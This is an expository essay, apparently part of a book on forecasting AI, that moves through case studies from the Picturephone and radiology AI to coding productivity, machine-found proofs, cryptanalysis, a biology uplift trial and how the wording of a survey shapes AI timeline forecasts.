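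People have blamed the Picturephone's failure on its price, the shortage of other subscribers to call, and a dislike of being seen. The engineer A. Michael Noll, who had worked on market research at AT&T, favoured the last explanation. NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* quotes an article in which Noll wrote that the failure "had little to do with either technology or cost". When he asked lecture audiences, some people said they would like to see the person they were calling, but hardly any wanted to be seen, and several said they would pay extra not to have video.

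The shortage of other subscribers alone would have made the service fail. With 33 sets in Pittsburgh, a subscriber could see at most 32 other people. Even three million AT&T subscribers would have equaled only about 2.5% of the roughly 120 million telephones in the United States in 1970. A customer would have paid $160 a month for a picture on perhaps one call in 40, unless the people they called were unusually likely to have a set.

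AT&T tried again in 1992 with a videophone that worked over an ordinary telephone line. Users no longer paid a monthly charge for special wiring, but each set cost $1,499, so two relatives who wanted to see each other had to spend almost $3,000. The picture was also poor, at ten frames a second. According to Digital Trends, AT&T cut the price by $500 the next year and gave up by 1995. Noll had predicted the failure, arguing that people's feelings about being seen had not changed.

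Later events count against that explanation. Skype offered free video calls between computers from 2006. Knight (2020) notes in *The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago* that video calling became mainstream only once it was standard on smartphones, and gives the iPhone 4 of 2010 as an early success. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped people from meeting in person, Zoom's daily meeting participants rose from about 10 million to 300 million in four months.

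People still minded how they looked. But by then they already owned a camera and a screen, bought for other reasons, so a video call cost nothing extra and almost everyone they knew could receive one. They could also turn the camera on or off for each call. Most of them still make voice calls, which suggests that Noll was right about some calls but wrong to generalise to all of them. A better forecast in 1970 would have started by estimating when most households would own the equipment anyway.

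The case is also a reason to be wary of a seller's own sales forecasts. According to NYU Poly Archives' *The Genesis of the Picturephone*, AT&T had connected nearly every household that wanted a telephone and needed something new to sell. Just before the launch, Bell Labs' *The Picture of the Future* promised a "profound effect on communications". Noll thought that once senior managers had committed to a product, their company's market research would include only the good news. The 71 booth calls were public evidence of what customers did when they had to pay, and were a far better guide than the forecast.

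### Reading medical images

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, then added, "It might be ten years" (quoted in Inside Story).

The forecast seemed to gain support in 2017, when researchers at Stanford University introduced CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, points out that it is free, runs on a single consumer graphics card and classifies a scan in under a second, so neither price nor speed prevented its use. But the test was narrow. It compared the model with four radiologists on 420 X-rays, for one disease, and the radiologists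 knew nothing about the patients.

Ten years after Hinton's forecast, the job market for radiologists is unusually good. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), for *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, that the United States has about 10% more active radiologists than in 2016. Their average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 a recruitment site counted 7,469 open jobs, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Hospitals also offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025.

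Some accounts of the shortage confuse radiologists with technologists, who operate the scanners. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is about 600 people short, but these are technologists, and Hinton's forecast was about radiologists.

Hinton said in 2025 that the forecast had been only about analysing images. There is now good evidence that AI helps with that narrower task. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, describe a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. For half the women, an AI system marked suspicious areas and sorted the images so that most went to one radiologist and the riskiest went to two.

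Screening found 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The totals include interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed within two years of a clear scan. In both groups, 1.5% of healthy women had false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI had cut the number of readings by 44%.

The higher detection rate may overstate the medical benefit. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76. But there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93), and that difference could easily be chance. Many of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Some were probably dangerous tumours that doctors caught early and others may never have harmed anyone, but the trial can't yet separate the two groups.

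The trial tested using fewer radiologists per scan, but a radiologist still read every image. The savings may not carry over to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram and there is no second reading to drop. Good evidence of this kind also takes time. The first women joined in April 2021, and the main result appeared in January 2026, when the software was nearly five years old.

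### Why better image reading did not mean fewer radiologists

Part of the reason is the models themselves. Mousa reports that a model's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from hospitals outside its training data. Most models also look for only one condition in one type of scan. Better models could fix both problems, but the other reasons would remain even if models read every scan perfectly.

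A 2012 study in three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI made reading instant and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle 1/(1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.56 times as many patients. If it halved the reading time, the factor would be only 1.22. Radiologists who work from home for a reading service probably spend much more of their day on images than hospital radiologists do, so AI could affect their jobs sooner.

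Demand has grown as well. If AI saves 20% of a radiologist's time per scan and doctors order 25% more scans, hospitals need as many radiologists as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, radiologists' case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because the population is ageing. Something similar happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images. Mousa reports that the change made radiologists at one Vancouver hospital 27% more productive with X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans, but the hospital laid nobody off. In the United States, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

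Laws and insurance contracts also require a doctor. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the US, demands much more of software that works alone than of software that assists a doctor. The maker of a stand-alone program must show, among other things, that it will reject images it can't read properly. Many malpractice insurers cover only diagnoses that a licensed doctor has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026 that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* replies that this would shift the risk of mistakes to patients. If Katz is right, the law is the main obstacle for some kinds of scan, and for those, forecasters should follow legislators more closely than benchmarks.

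Payment is a separate obstacle from legality. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. A hospital that let software make that reading would lose the income even if the software were legal and insured. MedScout, a company that sells data on the medical market, found that payment determines which imaging tools spread. It also found that hospitals buy AI to handle more scans rather than to replace staff (Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026)).

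Payment can also spread a tool that doesn't work. Earlier software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms did well in trials, and Medicare began paying for its use in 2001, at about $7 extra per scan. By 2010, American clinics used it on about 74% of mammograms. But Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms in which clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. In another experiment, specialists who saw the computer's marks found about half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without the marks found 68%. Many seemed to assume that an unmarked film was clear. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018. A forecaster who sees wide adoption should therefore check whether users would still want the product without a subsidy.

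Only some of these factors kept AI out of hospitals. Rising demand gave busy departments more reason to buy it. That demand explains why the number of radiologists did not fall, which is a separate question from whether they use AI.

### Writing code and releasing software

Software developers face few of these restrictions. Most of them need no licence or insurer's approval to use AI, so their work is a good test of what happens when the legal obstacles are missing.

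*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. It covered three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone. The table adds up the estimated effects of adopting all three.

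| What the study counted | Amount after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes offered for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. The 30% figure excludes agents that work alone, because they can't publish a release themselves and the study could not measure their indirect effect on releases.

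Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing or testing. They fitted it to the autocomplete results. If people's effort stays the same and the previous stage produces *x* times as much, their estimates imply that the next stage produces

(0.75*x*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.3, and the formula gives 1.55 for files, close to the measured 1.51. As *x* grows without limit, the result approaches 1.59. Applying the formula five times, once for each stage from files to releases, shows that even an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by only about 9%. Autocomplete had already raised them by 10%.

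Agents that work alongside developers raised releases by a further 20%, more than this limit allows. That fits the paper's explanation that agents also help with later stages, such as preparing changes for review. The model is highly simplified, as the paper acknowledges, and treats all five stages as equally dependent on people. But it explains why further speeding up a tool that only writes code may add few releases, while a tool that also tests and reviews the code has more room to increase them.

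Even the software that developers did release often attracted few users. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet total use of each month's new apps, measured over their first three months, did not rise in Apple's, Google's or Chrome's stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86% during 2025. The number of apps with at least ten ratings didn't necessarily fall, though. It would have stayed the same if releases rose by half while the share fell from 21% to 14%.

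The study's data don't show whether the new apps were worse or people had no more time for apps. They also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where projects such as GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot program would show up first. And the developers chose when to adopt AI, perhaps at the start of a busy period. As a check, the same analysis was run on Docker, a programming tool without AI, and showed a lasting 23% rise in commits. That is too small to explain the effect of the agents, but it is close in size to the whole effect on releases, so the true gain in releases could be smaller than 30%.

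The gap is likely to narrow as agents take over more stages. The study found that one agent, Claude Code, had a much larger effect on commits after a stronger model became available in late 2025. In the meantime, Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer advises companies to use smaller teams and move people to the later stages of the work.

### Whether AI is a normal technology

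Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who helped to measure the reliability of agents at Princeton, have made a general forecast based on cases like these. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the economy profoundly, but over decades, with people and institutions controlling the pace.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating four stages that can happen at different speeds: researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, individuals start to use the products, and whole industries reorganise around them. A benchmark score measures the first stage. A model can pass the bar exam long before it can do a lawyer's job, because the job doesn't consist of answering exam questions. Electric motors show why the last stage takes so long. Factory owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one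 large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and caution to slow adoption further.

One objection is that people have taken up AI unusually fast. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that it spread faster than the personal computer and that at least 700 million people use leading systems every week. Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered that such counts include people who use AI only briefly. A worker who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user, even if their job has hardly changed. They can both be right, because people can use a free website without building the new factory that a new way of working requires.

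A second objection is that the forecast assumes AI will keep roughly its present abilities. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) criticises the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add only about 0.7% to output in ten years. Acemoglu started from the 20% of work that language models could affect, then assumed that only 23% of it would be profitable to automate, a figure from a study of visual tasks by Svanberg and colleagues. That leaves less than 5% of work, with modest savings on each task. Erdil accepts this calculation if AI only leads to better chatbots, but expects most of the gains to come from tasks that AI could not yet do. In 2013, for instance, two researchers ranked jobs by how easily computers could do them, assuming that a programmer would have to write out the rules for each task. Within a few years, neural networks were learning tasks without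 such rules.

Erdil's argument is about what AI will be able to do, so it doesn't directly answer a claim about how slowly people adopt it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, connected ability to adoption in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. A company that buys a chatbot has to redesign its work around the chatbot's gaps. It would have to redesign much less for an AI that could join like a new remote employee, reading documents, attending meetings and asking colleagues for help, because companies already know how to take on employees. Aschenbrenner thought companies might still be integrating the older tools when such a system arrived, so its economic effect would come as a sudden jump.

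This reply is strong where the obstacle is work people still have to do. An AI that could review, test and release software would remove most of the losses that Demirer and colleagues measured. One that could also advise doctors and supervise scans would remove the limit of 1.56 on what a radiologist can handle. But neither would change Medicare's payment rule, give people more time to use apps, or make an insurer accept unlimited liability. So even AI that does the whole job would probably spread through medicine at the speed Narayanan and Kapoor expect, though it could spread much faster in unregulated office work.

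AI that improves itself faces the fewest obstacles. A company that uses its own model to do research needs no customers or changes in the law, its engineers can judge the results quickly, and it can keep the gains to itself. It still needs chips and time for experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor's four-stage account suggests that faster research would leave the later stages as slow as before. That is plausible for hospitals but less so for AI companies, which are both the inventors and the first users. A forecaster can accept the four-stage account for most of the economy and still expect AI research to be an exception.

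Evidence from the next few years could help settle the disagreement. If AI fits into existing jobs as easily as Aschenbrenner expects, the rise in releases should catch up with the rise in commits without companies having to reorganise first. If the rise in releases stays near 30% while agents become able to do every stage of the work, Narayanan and Kapoor will have the better explanation.

### Putting a date on an obstacle

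For each obstacle, a forecaster can ask who can remove it, what they would gain, and how long a similar change took before. The forecast also depends on whether the steps have to happen one after another.

Suppose a model reads chest X-rays as accurately as good radiologists, and a forecaster wants to know when American hospitals will let it work alone. A convincing trial might take three years, regulatory approval one year, a change in Medicare's payment rule two years, and new insurance contracts one year. The whole process would take seven years if each step has to wait for the previous one, but five if the last three can all begin when the trial ends.

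If the forecaster gives each of those three decisions a 60% chance of coming in time, the chance that all three do is about 22% if the decisions are independent. But a very good trial would persuade the regulator, Medicare and the insurers together, and a scandal would put off all three. If the three decisions always went the same way, the chance would be 60%, so a sensible estimate is between 22% and 60%.

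Someone may also get around an obstacle before the rules change. IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few that American clinics may use without a doctor reading the images. Insurers' reluctance could have kept it out of clinics, but its maker, Digital Diagnostics, solved that by promising to pay for damages from the program's mistakes, as long as the clinic takes good enough photographs and uses the program only on adults not already diagnosed with this eye damage.

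## Uses for which one success is enough

Whether an AI system that usually fails is useful depends on the purpose. A hospital can't use a program that reads one scan in a hundred correctly, however cheap it is. But a mathematician looking for a proof, or a standards agency checking an encryption scheme for flaws, needs only one success and can discard the failures.

### When a 1% success rate is enough

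Suppose a company spends $1 million a year running a program on its servers. An AI model proposes faster versions for $5 each. Only 1% of them work, and each of those cuts the bill by 5%. Testing each version automatically costs 10 cents. By the cost-per-success formula, a working version costs ($5 + $0.10) ÷ 0.01 = $510, and it saves $50,000 a year for as long as the company uses the program. The same 1% success rate would make a model worthless for answering customers' questions.

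The search is worthwhile because testing is cheap, rejected versions do no harm and the saving lasts. If an engineer had to spend an hour on each version, at $120 an hour, a working one would cost $12,500. Repeated attempts don't help when a result loses its value too quickly, as when a correct translation of a live speech arrives the next day.

The company also has to allow for bad luck. At a 1% success rate, 100 attempts give only a 63% chance of at least one success, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. On a single hard problem, the model's true chance of success may even be zero, which is hard to distinguish from bad luck. A user with many problems to solve is safer, since a few successes can make up for the problems the model never solves.

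When successes are rare, the check must also be very accurate. If 100 of 10,000 proposed versions work, a test that wrongly passes 1% of the bad ones lets through 99 of them, so about half of the versions that pass are bad. To reduce that share to 1%, the test could wrongly pass only about one in 10,000 bad versions.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can use a computer to check proofs accurately. In the proof-checking language Lean, the author of a proof writes the definitions, the theorem and every step in a form that a computer can follow. A small program then rejects the proof unless each step follows from earlier ones. An AI model can therefore fail thousands of times without taking up a mathematician's time. One success is enough, because a proof stays valid and anyone can build on it.

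AI models produced several such proofs in 2026. In October, OpenAI announced a proof, formalised in Lean, that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains OpenAI's result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). An internal research version of Claude found another disproof, also formalised in Lean, which appeared as Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

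In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from taking one of his papers, filling in the details and verifying the proof. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he wrote that he had "failed to imagine" that AI models would find the proofs themselves within five years. He no longer predicts what they will prove next, though he still doubts that they will settle the P versus NP problem without new ideas from people.

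A person still has to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one they care about, but this is much less work than checking the proof. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes another OpenAI result whose paper was 111 pages long, while the file stating the formal theorem was short and readable. Maier noticed that the formal theorem covers methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the paper's version also allows division. The difference matters little here, but a person has to read the formal statement to find it.

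Without a formal proof, checking can again take the most effort. In October, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers, none of them formalised, after someone found a sign error. A forecaster should expect AI to become useful sooner in the parts of mathematics that are easy to express in Lean.

### The attack on HAWK

One success can also be enough in cryptography. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Digital signatures prove who sent a message. HAWK's designers included researchers at Leiden University and Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The scheme was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

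Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use. For the smallest version of HAWK, the estimated work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, but restoring the original security would have meant doubling the key size, which removed much of HAWK's appeal.

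The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack (The Hacker News, 2026). They had known about it since June, when Anthropic showed it to them.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack exposed no one's data. It was valuable to NIST because the agency could drop the scheme before anyone depended on it. The $100,000 paid for a search that succeeded, so the average cost of finding a flaw, counting failed searches, could be much higher. But even if nine similar searches had found nothing, the total would have been $1 million, probably far less than the cost of replacing a signature scheme already in use around the world.

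The researchers could easily check the HAWK attack by running it. Mythos Preview also improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere, by a factor of 200 to 800. The full cipher remains secure. Nobody can check the improved attack by running it, because it needs far too much data. The model took a week to find the improvement, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

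Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the AES result and writing the paper. At $150 an hour, 300 hours would add $45,000 to the $100,000 the model cost. A check this expensive would make the search unaffordable if a model succeeded once in a hundred attempts.

### Algorithms for inputs that never occur

The HAWK attack was useful in itself, but the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis was not useful to anyone with a formula to solve. Fortnow expects no version of the new 3-SAT algorithm to ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, an established practical method for solving such problems. A forecaster therefore has to ask separately what the result is good for and what else a system that can find such results could do.

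The new 3-SAT methods are examples of galactic algorithms, which beat their rivals only on inputs too large to occur. The computer scientists Richard Lipton and Ken Regan chose the name because nobody on Earth will ever have data on which to use them. Such algorithms exist because theorists usually measure how fast the work grows as the input gets larger, and ignore constant factors. If one method takes *A* × *n*^*a* steps and another takes *B* × *n*^*b*, where *a* is smaller than *b*, the first wins only when *n* is greater than

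(*A*/*B*)^(1/(*b* − *a*))

A method with a slightly better exponent and a huge constant may therefore never be worth using.

For 3-SAT, trying every combination of *n* variables takes about 2^*n* steps. The new bound replaces the exponent *n* with a constant times

*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)

This grows more slowly than *n*, which is enough to disprove the hypothesis, but the difference appears only at enormous sizes. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant of 1, the new exponent for a million variables is still about 0.97*n*. The real constants are much worse. Majdoddin (2026) estimated in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that, for formulas with as many clauses as variables, Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best existing methods at about 2^33,858 clauses.

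Majdoddin, working with newer Claude models, lowered this to about 2^420 within days of the original paper. Majdoddin also proved that, for general 3-SAT formulas, no algorithm built in the same way can offer an advantage below about 2^6,000 variables, however much anyone improves the constants. A practical algorithm would therefore need a different idea, so forecasters have little reason to read the early drop as the start of a steep trend like the fall in the price of an ARC score.

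OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication raises the same question about an operation that computers perform constantly, including when they run neural networks. The ordinary way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers takes *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply grids split into four blocks using seven block products instead of eight. Repeating the trick lowers the exponent to 2.81, and people use this method. By 2024 theorists had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, and outside researchers have since proved it in other ways. In November OpenAI released a proof, with the exponent formalised in Lean, that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

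OpenAI's October proof provided no explicit algorithm. Pass (2026) then constructed one in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, but described it as "galactic", with enormous constants. Ignoring those constants, going from *n*³ to *n*^2.25 would be a thousandfold speed-up for grids with 10,000 rows, from a trillion steps to a billion.

Pass gives no crossover size, but the proof's formulas allow a rough estimate. Each round of the method replaces a batch of products with 64 times as many smaller ones, which saves work only if they are small enough. Even with the best settings, the method beats the ordinary one only once it packs about 10^56 polynomial products together. The grids must then have at least the square of that number of rows, or about 10^112, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. More careful counting would lower the estimate, but not to a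 size that any computer could store.

The method therefore doesn't help at any practical size. The lower bound is useful to researchers because they can stop trying to reach an exponent of 2, which many had expected to achieve. Maier also concludes that the result would not change practical computing.

Some impractical methods later become useful. In 1960 Robert Gallager devised a way to correct errors in transmitted data that took too much computation for the machines of the time. Researchers rediscovered it in 1996, and many applications use it today. Later hardware had enough computing power for Gallager's method, but no plausible improvement in hardware will provide enough for a grid with 10^112 rows.

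In *Galactus the Devourer*, Recht (2026) calls complexity theory the best example of a field where people solve puzzles and forget the problem that led to them. This is a fair complaint about how useful the 9/4 result is, but a weaker objection to treating the proof as evidence of what AI can do. The model solved a problem that experts had failed to solve for more than fifty years, and the proof was just as hard to find whether or not anyone ever runs the algorithm.

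The HAWK attack is some evidence that this kind of ability carries over to practical work. Anthropic reports that within one year language models went from failing against even the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that expert reviewers had missed. But in both fields, a model can succeed through a long search for a result that people can recognise. Success in them is much weaker evidence that AI can run a hospital department or negotiate a contract, where a bad attempt does damage and people may not be able to tell for months whether it was bad.

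### Early warning from expensive tests

An expensive demonstration of a dangerous ability can give people time to prepare before the ability becomes cheap. The break-even formula for falling prices gives the length of this warning if the current price is the tester's budget and the target price is what an attacker can afford. Suppose a model can do something harmful for $100,000. If the price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, someone with $1,000 could do the same in about two to three years. A laboratory that spent $100,000 on testing would have that long to prepare, but one that spent only $1,000 would not see the ability until anyone else with $1,000 could use it. Governments and large criminal groups can already afford $100,000, so the warning helps only against people with less money.

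Generous tests also need many attempts. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, there is about a 90% chance that ten attempts will all fail. That success rate would be harmless if each failure exposed the attacker or took months, but it could be very dangerous if the attacker could immediately tell whether an attempt had worked and quietly try again. Companies can profit from rare successes under the same conditions.

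In the AES work, a short test could have missed Claude's ability to find the improved attack. In the first runs, Claude concluded that there was nothing easy to find and suggested changing the target. It found the attack only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for original ideas and let it work for days. It produced about a billion tokens before the attack reached its final form.

A failure after a large, persistent effort is therefore much better evidence of safety than a failure in a quick test, though it isn't proof, since another team might use the model more skilfully. Successes also need careful interpretation. The researcher who worked on HAWK was not an expert in that branch of cryptography but did have a background in theoretical computer science, so the result doesn't show what a complete beginner could do. The estimate of the warning time is based on the falling price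 of running models, so it is a poor guide to harmful projects that also need equipment, materials and practical skill.

### A trial with 153 novices

AI models had scored so well on written tests of laboratory knowledge that many people feared they would help novices do dangerous work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this fear with a randomised trial of 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

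All 153 participants could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. The main measure was whether a person completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without, overestimating both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help them.

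The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn typical novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It is only weak evidence that the models gave no help at all, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

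Other measures suggest a modest benefit. Participants succeeded most often at the core task of growing cells, which 69% of the AI group completed, compared with 55% of the others. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

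The trial can't show how much the models of late 2026 would help. Some of the obstacles came from the models, which often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Better models could remove those obstacles. Others came from the novices, who sometimes didn't know what to ask or failed to recognise a bad answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Improving the models' written advice may help less with that. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case at the frontier.

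The trial also did not test experts or the full difficulty of a real project. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous process. Leaving out experts could make the trial understate the danger, and leaving out these difficulties could make it overstate what novices can achieve by themselves.

The comparison with HAWK also has limits. A model can try thousands of mathematical ideas in a day, but a laboratory attempt may take a week and use up materials, so a 1% success rate is much less useful in a laboratory. But an average over 77 people could easily miss a large benefit to one unusually capable person, and one such person is enough to cause some kinds of harm.

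A repeat with current models would have to be much larger. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They could learn more from fewer people by using the number of steps each person completes as the main measure and by including some trained biologists.

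## Wording the forecasting question

In the biology trial, novices with AI did better at most of the intermediate steps but finished the core tasks no more often than those without it. A prediction that AI would "help novices in the laboratory" could therefore be judged right or wrong, depending on the measure. Predictions of dates have the same weakness. An ability may count as having arrived when it first succeeds, some years later if it also has to be cheap, and later still if people have to be buying it.

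### What a survey of AI researchers asked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers conducted in the autumn of 2023. Respondents estimated when each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry, would become feasible. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". Respondents had to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to.

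This standard sets no price or success rate and requires no demonstration, so it should produce earlier dates than almost any other wording. It is also hard to check, because if no laboratory attempts a task, nobody finds out whether one could have done it. The researchers gave folding laundry at least an even chance of becoming feasible by about 2033, but they were not forecasting when a household could buy a machine that does it.

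The survey's broader milestones do include cost. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. Both definitions include the instruction to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
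|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The 69-year gap between the 50% dates for tasks and occupations is hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 2016 and 2022 surveys had similar gaps. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 352 researchers in the 2016 survey gave full automation a 50% chance of happening within 122 years.

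Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or predicted when employers would actually replace workers, despite the instructions. That last mistake is easy to make, since few people have seen humans still doing a job that machines could do entirely.

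Changing only the form of the answer also changed the forecast dates. Half of the respondents gave years for set probabilities, while the others gave probabilities for set years. For machines that can do every task, the forecast chance reached 50% in 17 years with the first method and 34 years with the second. Forecasters can test themselves for this effect by answering both "When does the chance reach 50%?" and "What is the chance by 2035?", then checking that the answers agree.

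A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much to run as human labour. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a system should meet that limit about 8 to 12 months before it matches the cost of human labour.

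The median expert nevertheless expected this milestone in 2050, assuming it comes this century. That is three years later than the date given in 2023 for AI doing every task, although the newer definition leaves out physical work. The institute asked different people, and it asked when most of its panel would agree that the milestone had arrived, which could take longer than reaching it. The choice of people can matter even more. Half of the people in Epoch AI's survey about 2025 benchmarks expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. A forecaster who wants to measure the effect of wording therefore has to compare answers from the same people or similar groups.

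### Milestones with a budget

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, included a computing budget in the definition of its main 2025 milestone, the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) requires that a leading company be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must also finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 engineers would need 6,000 agents. An AI that could do everything the best engineer does, at the same speed and cost, would not count.

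Lifland estimated that AI would take 6.9 months to get from human cost and speed to the level required of a superhuman coder, if it kept improving at its 2024 pace. Jurkovic estimated 6 months, and forecasters at FutureSearch estimated 13.5. These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland's 80% range ran from 1 to 48 months. But someone who wanted to know when AI could replace a programmer at the same price should have expected a date earlier than those published for a superhuman coder.

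The group has since changed its milestone. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an Automated Coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, had moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. This definition needs no separate limits on price or reliability, because a company would consider both when choosing. But no company has to make the choice, so outsiders can't observe the answer. The milestone is also hard to forecast from benchmarks. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder.

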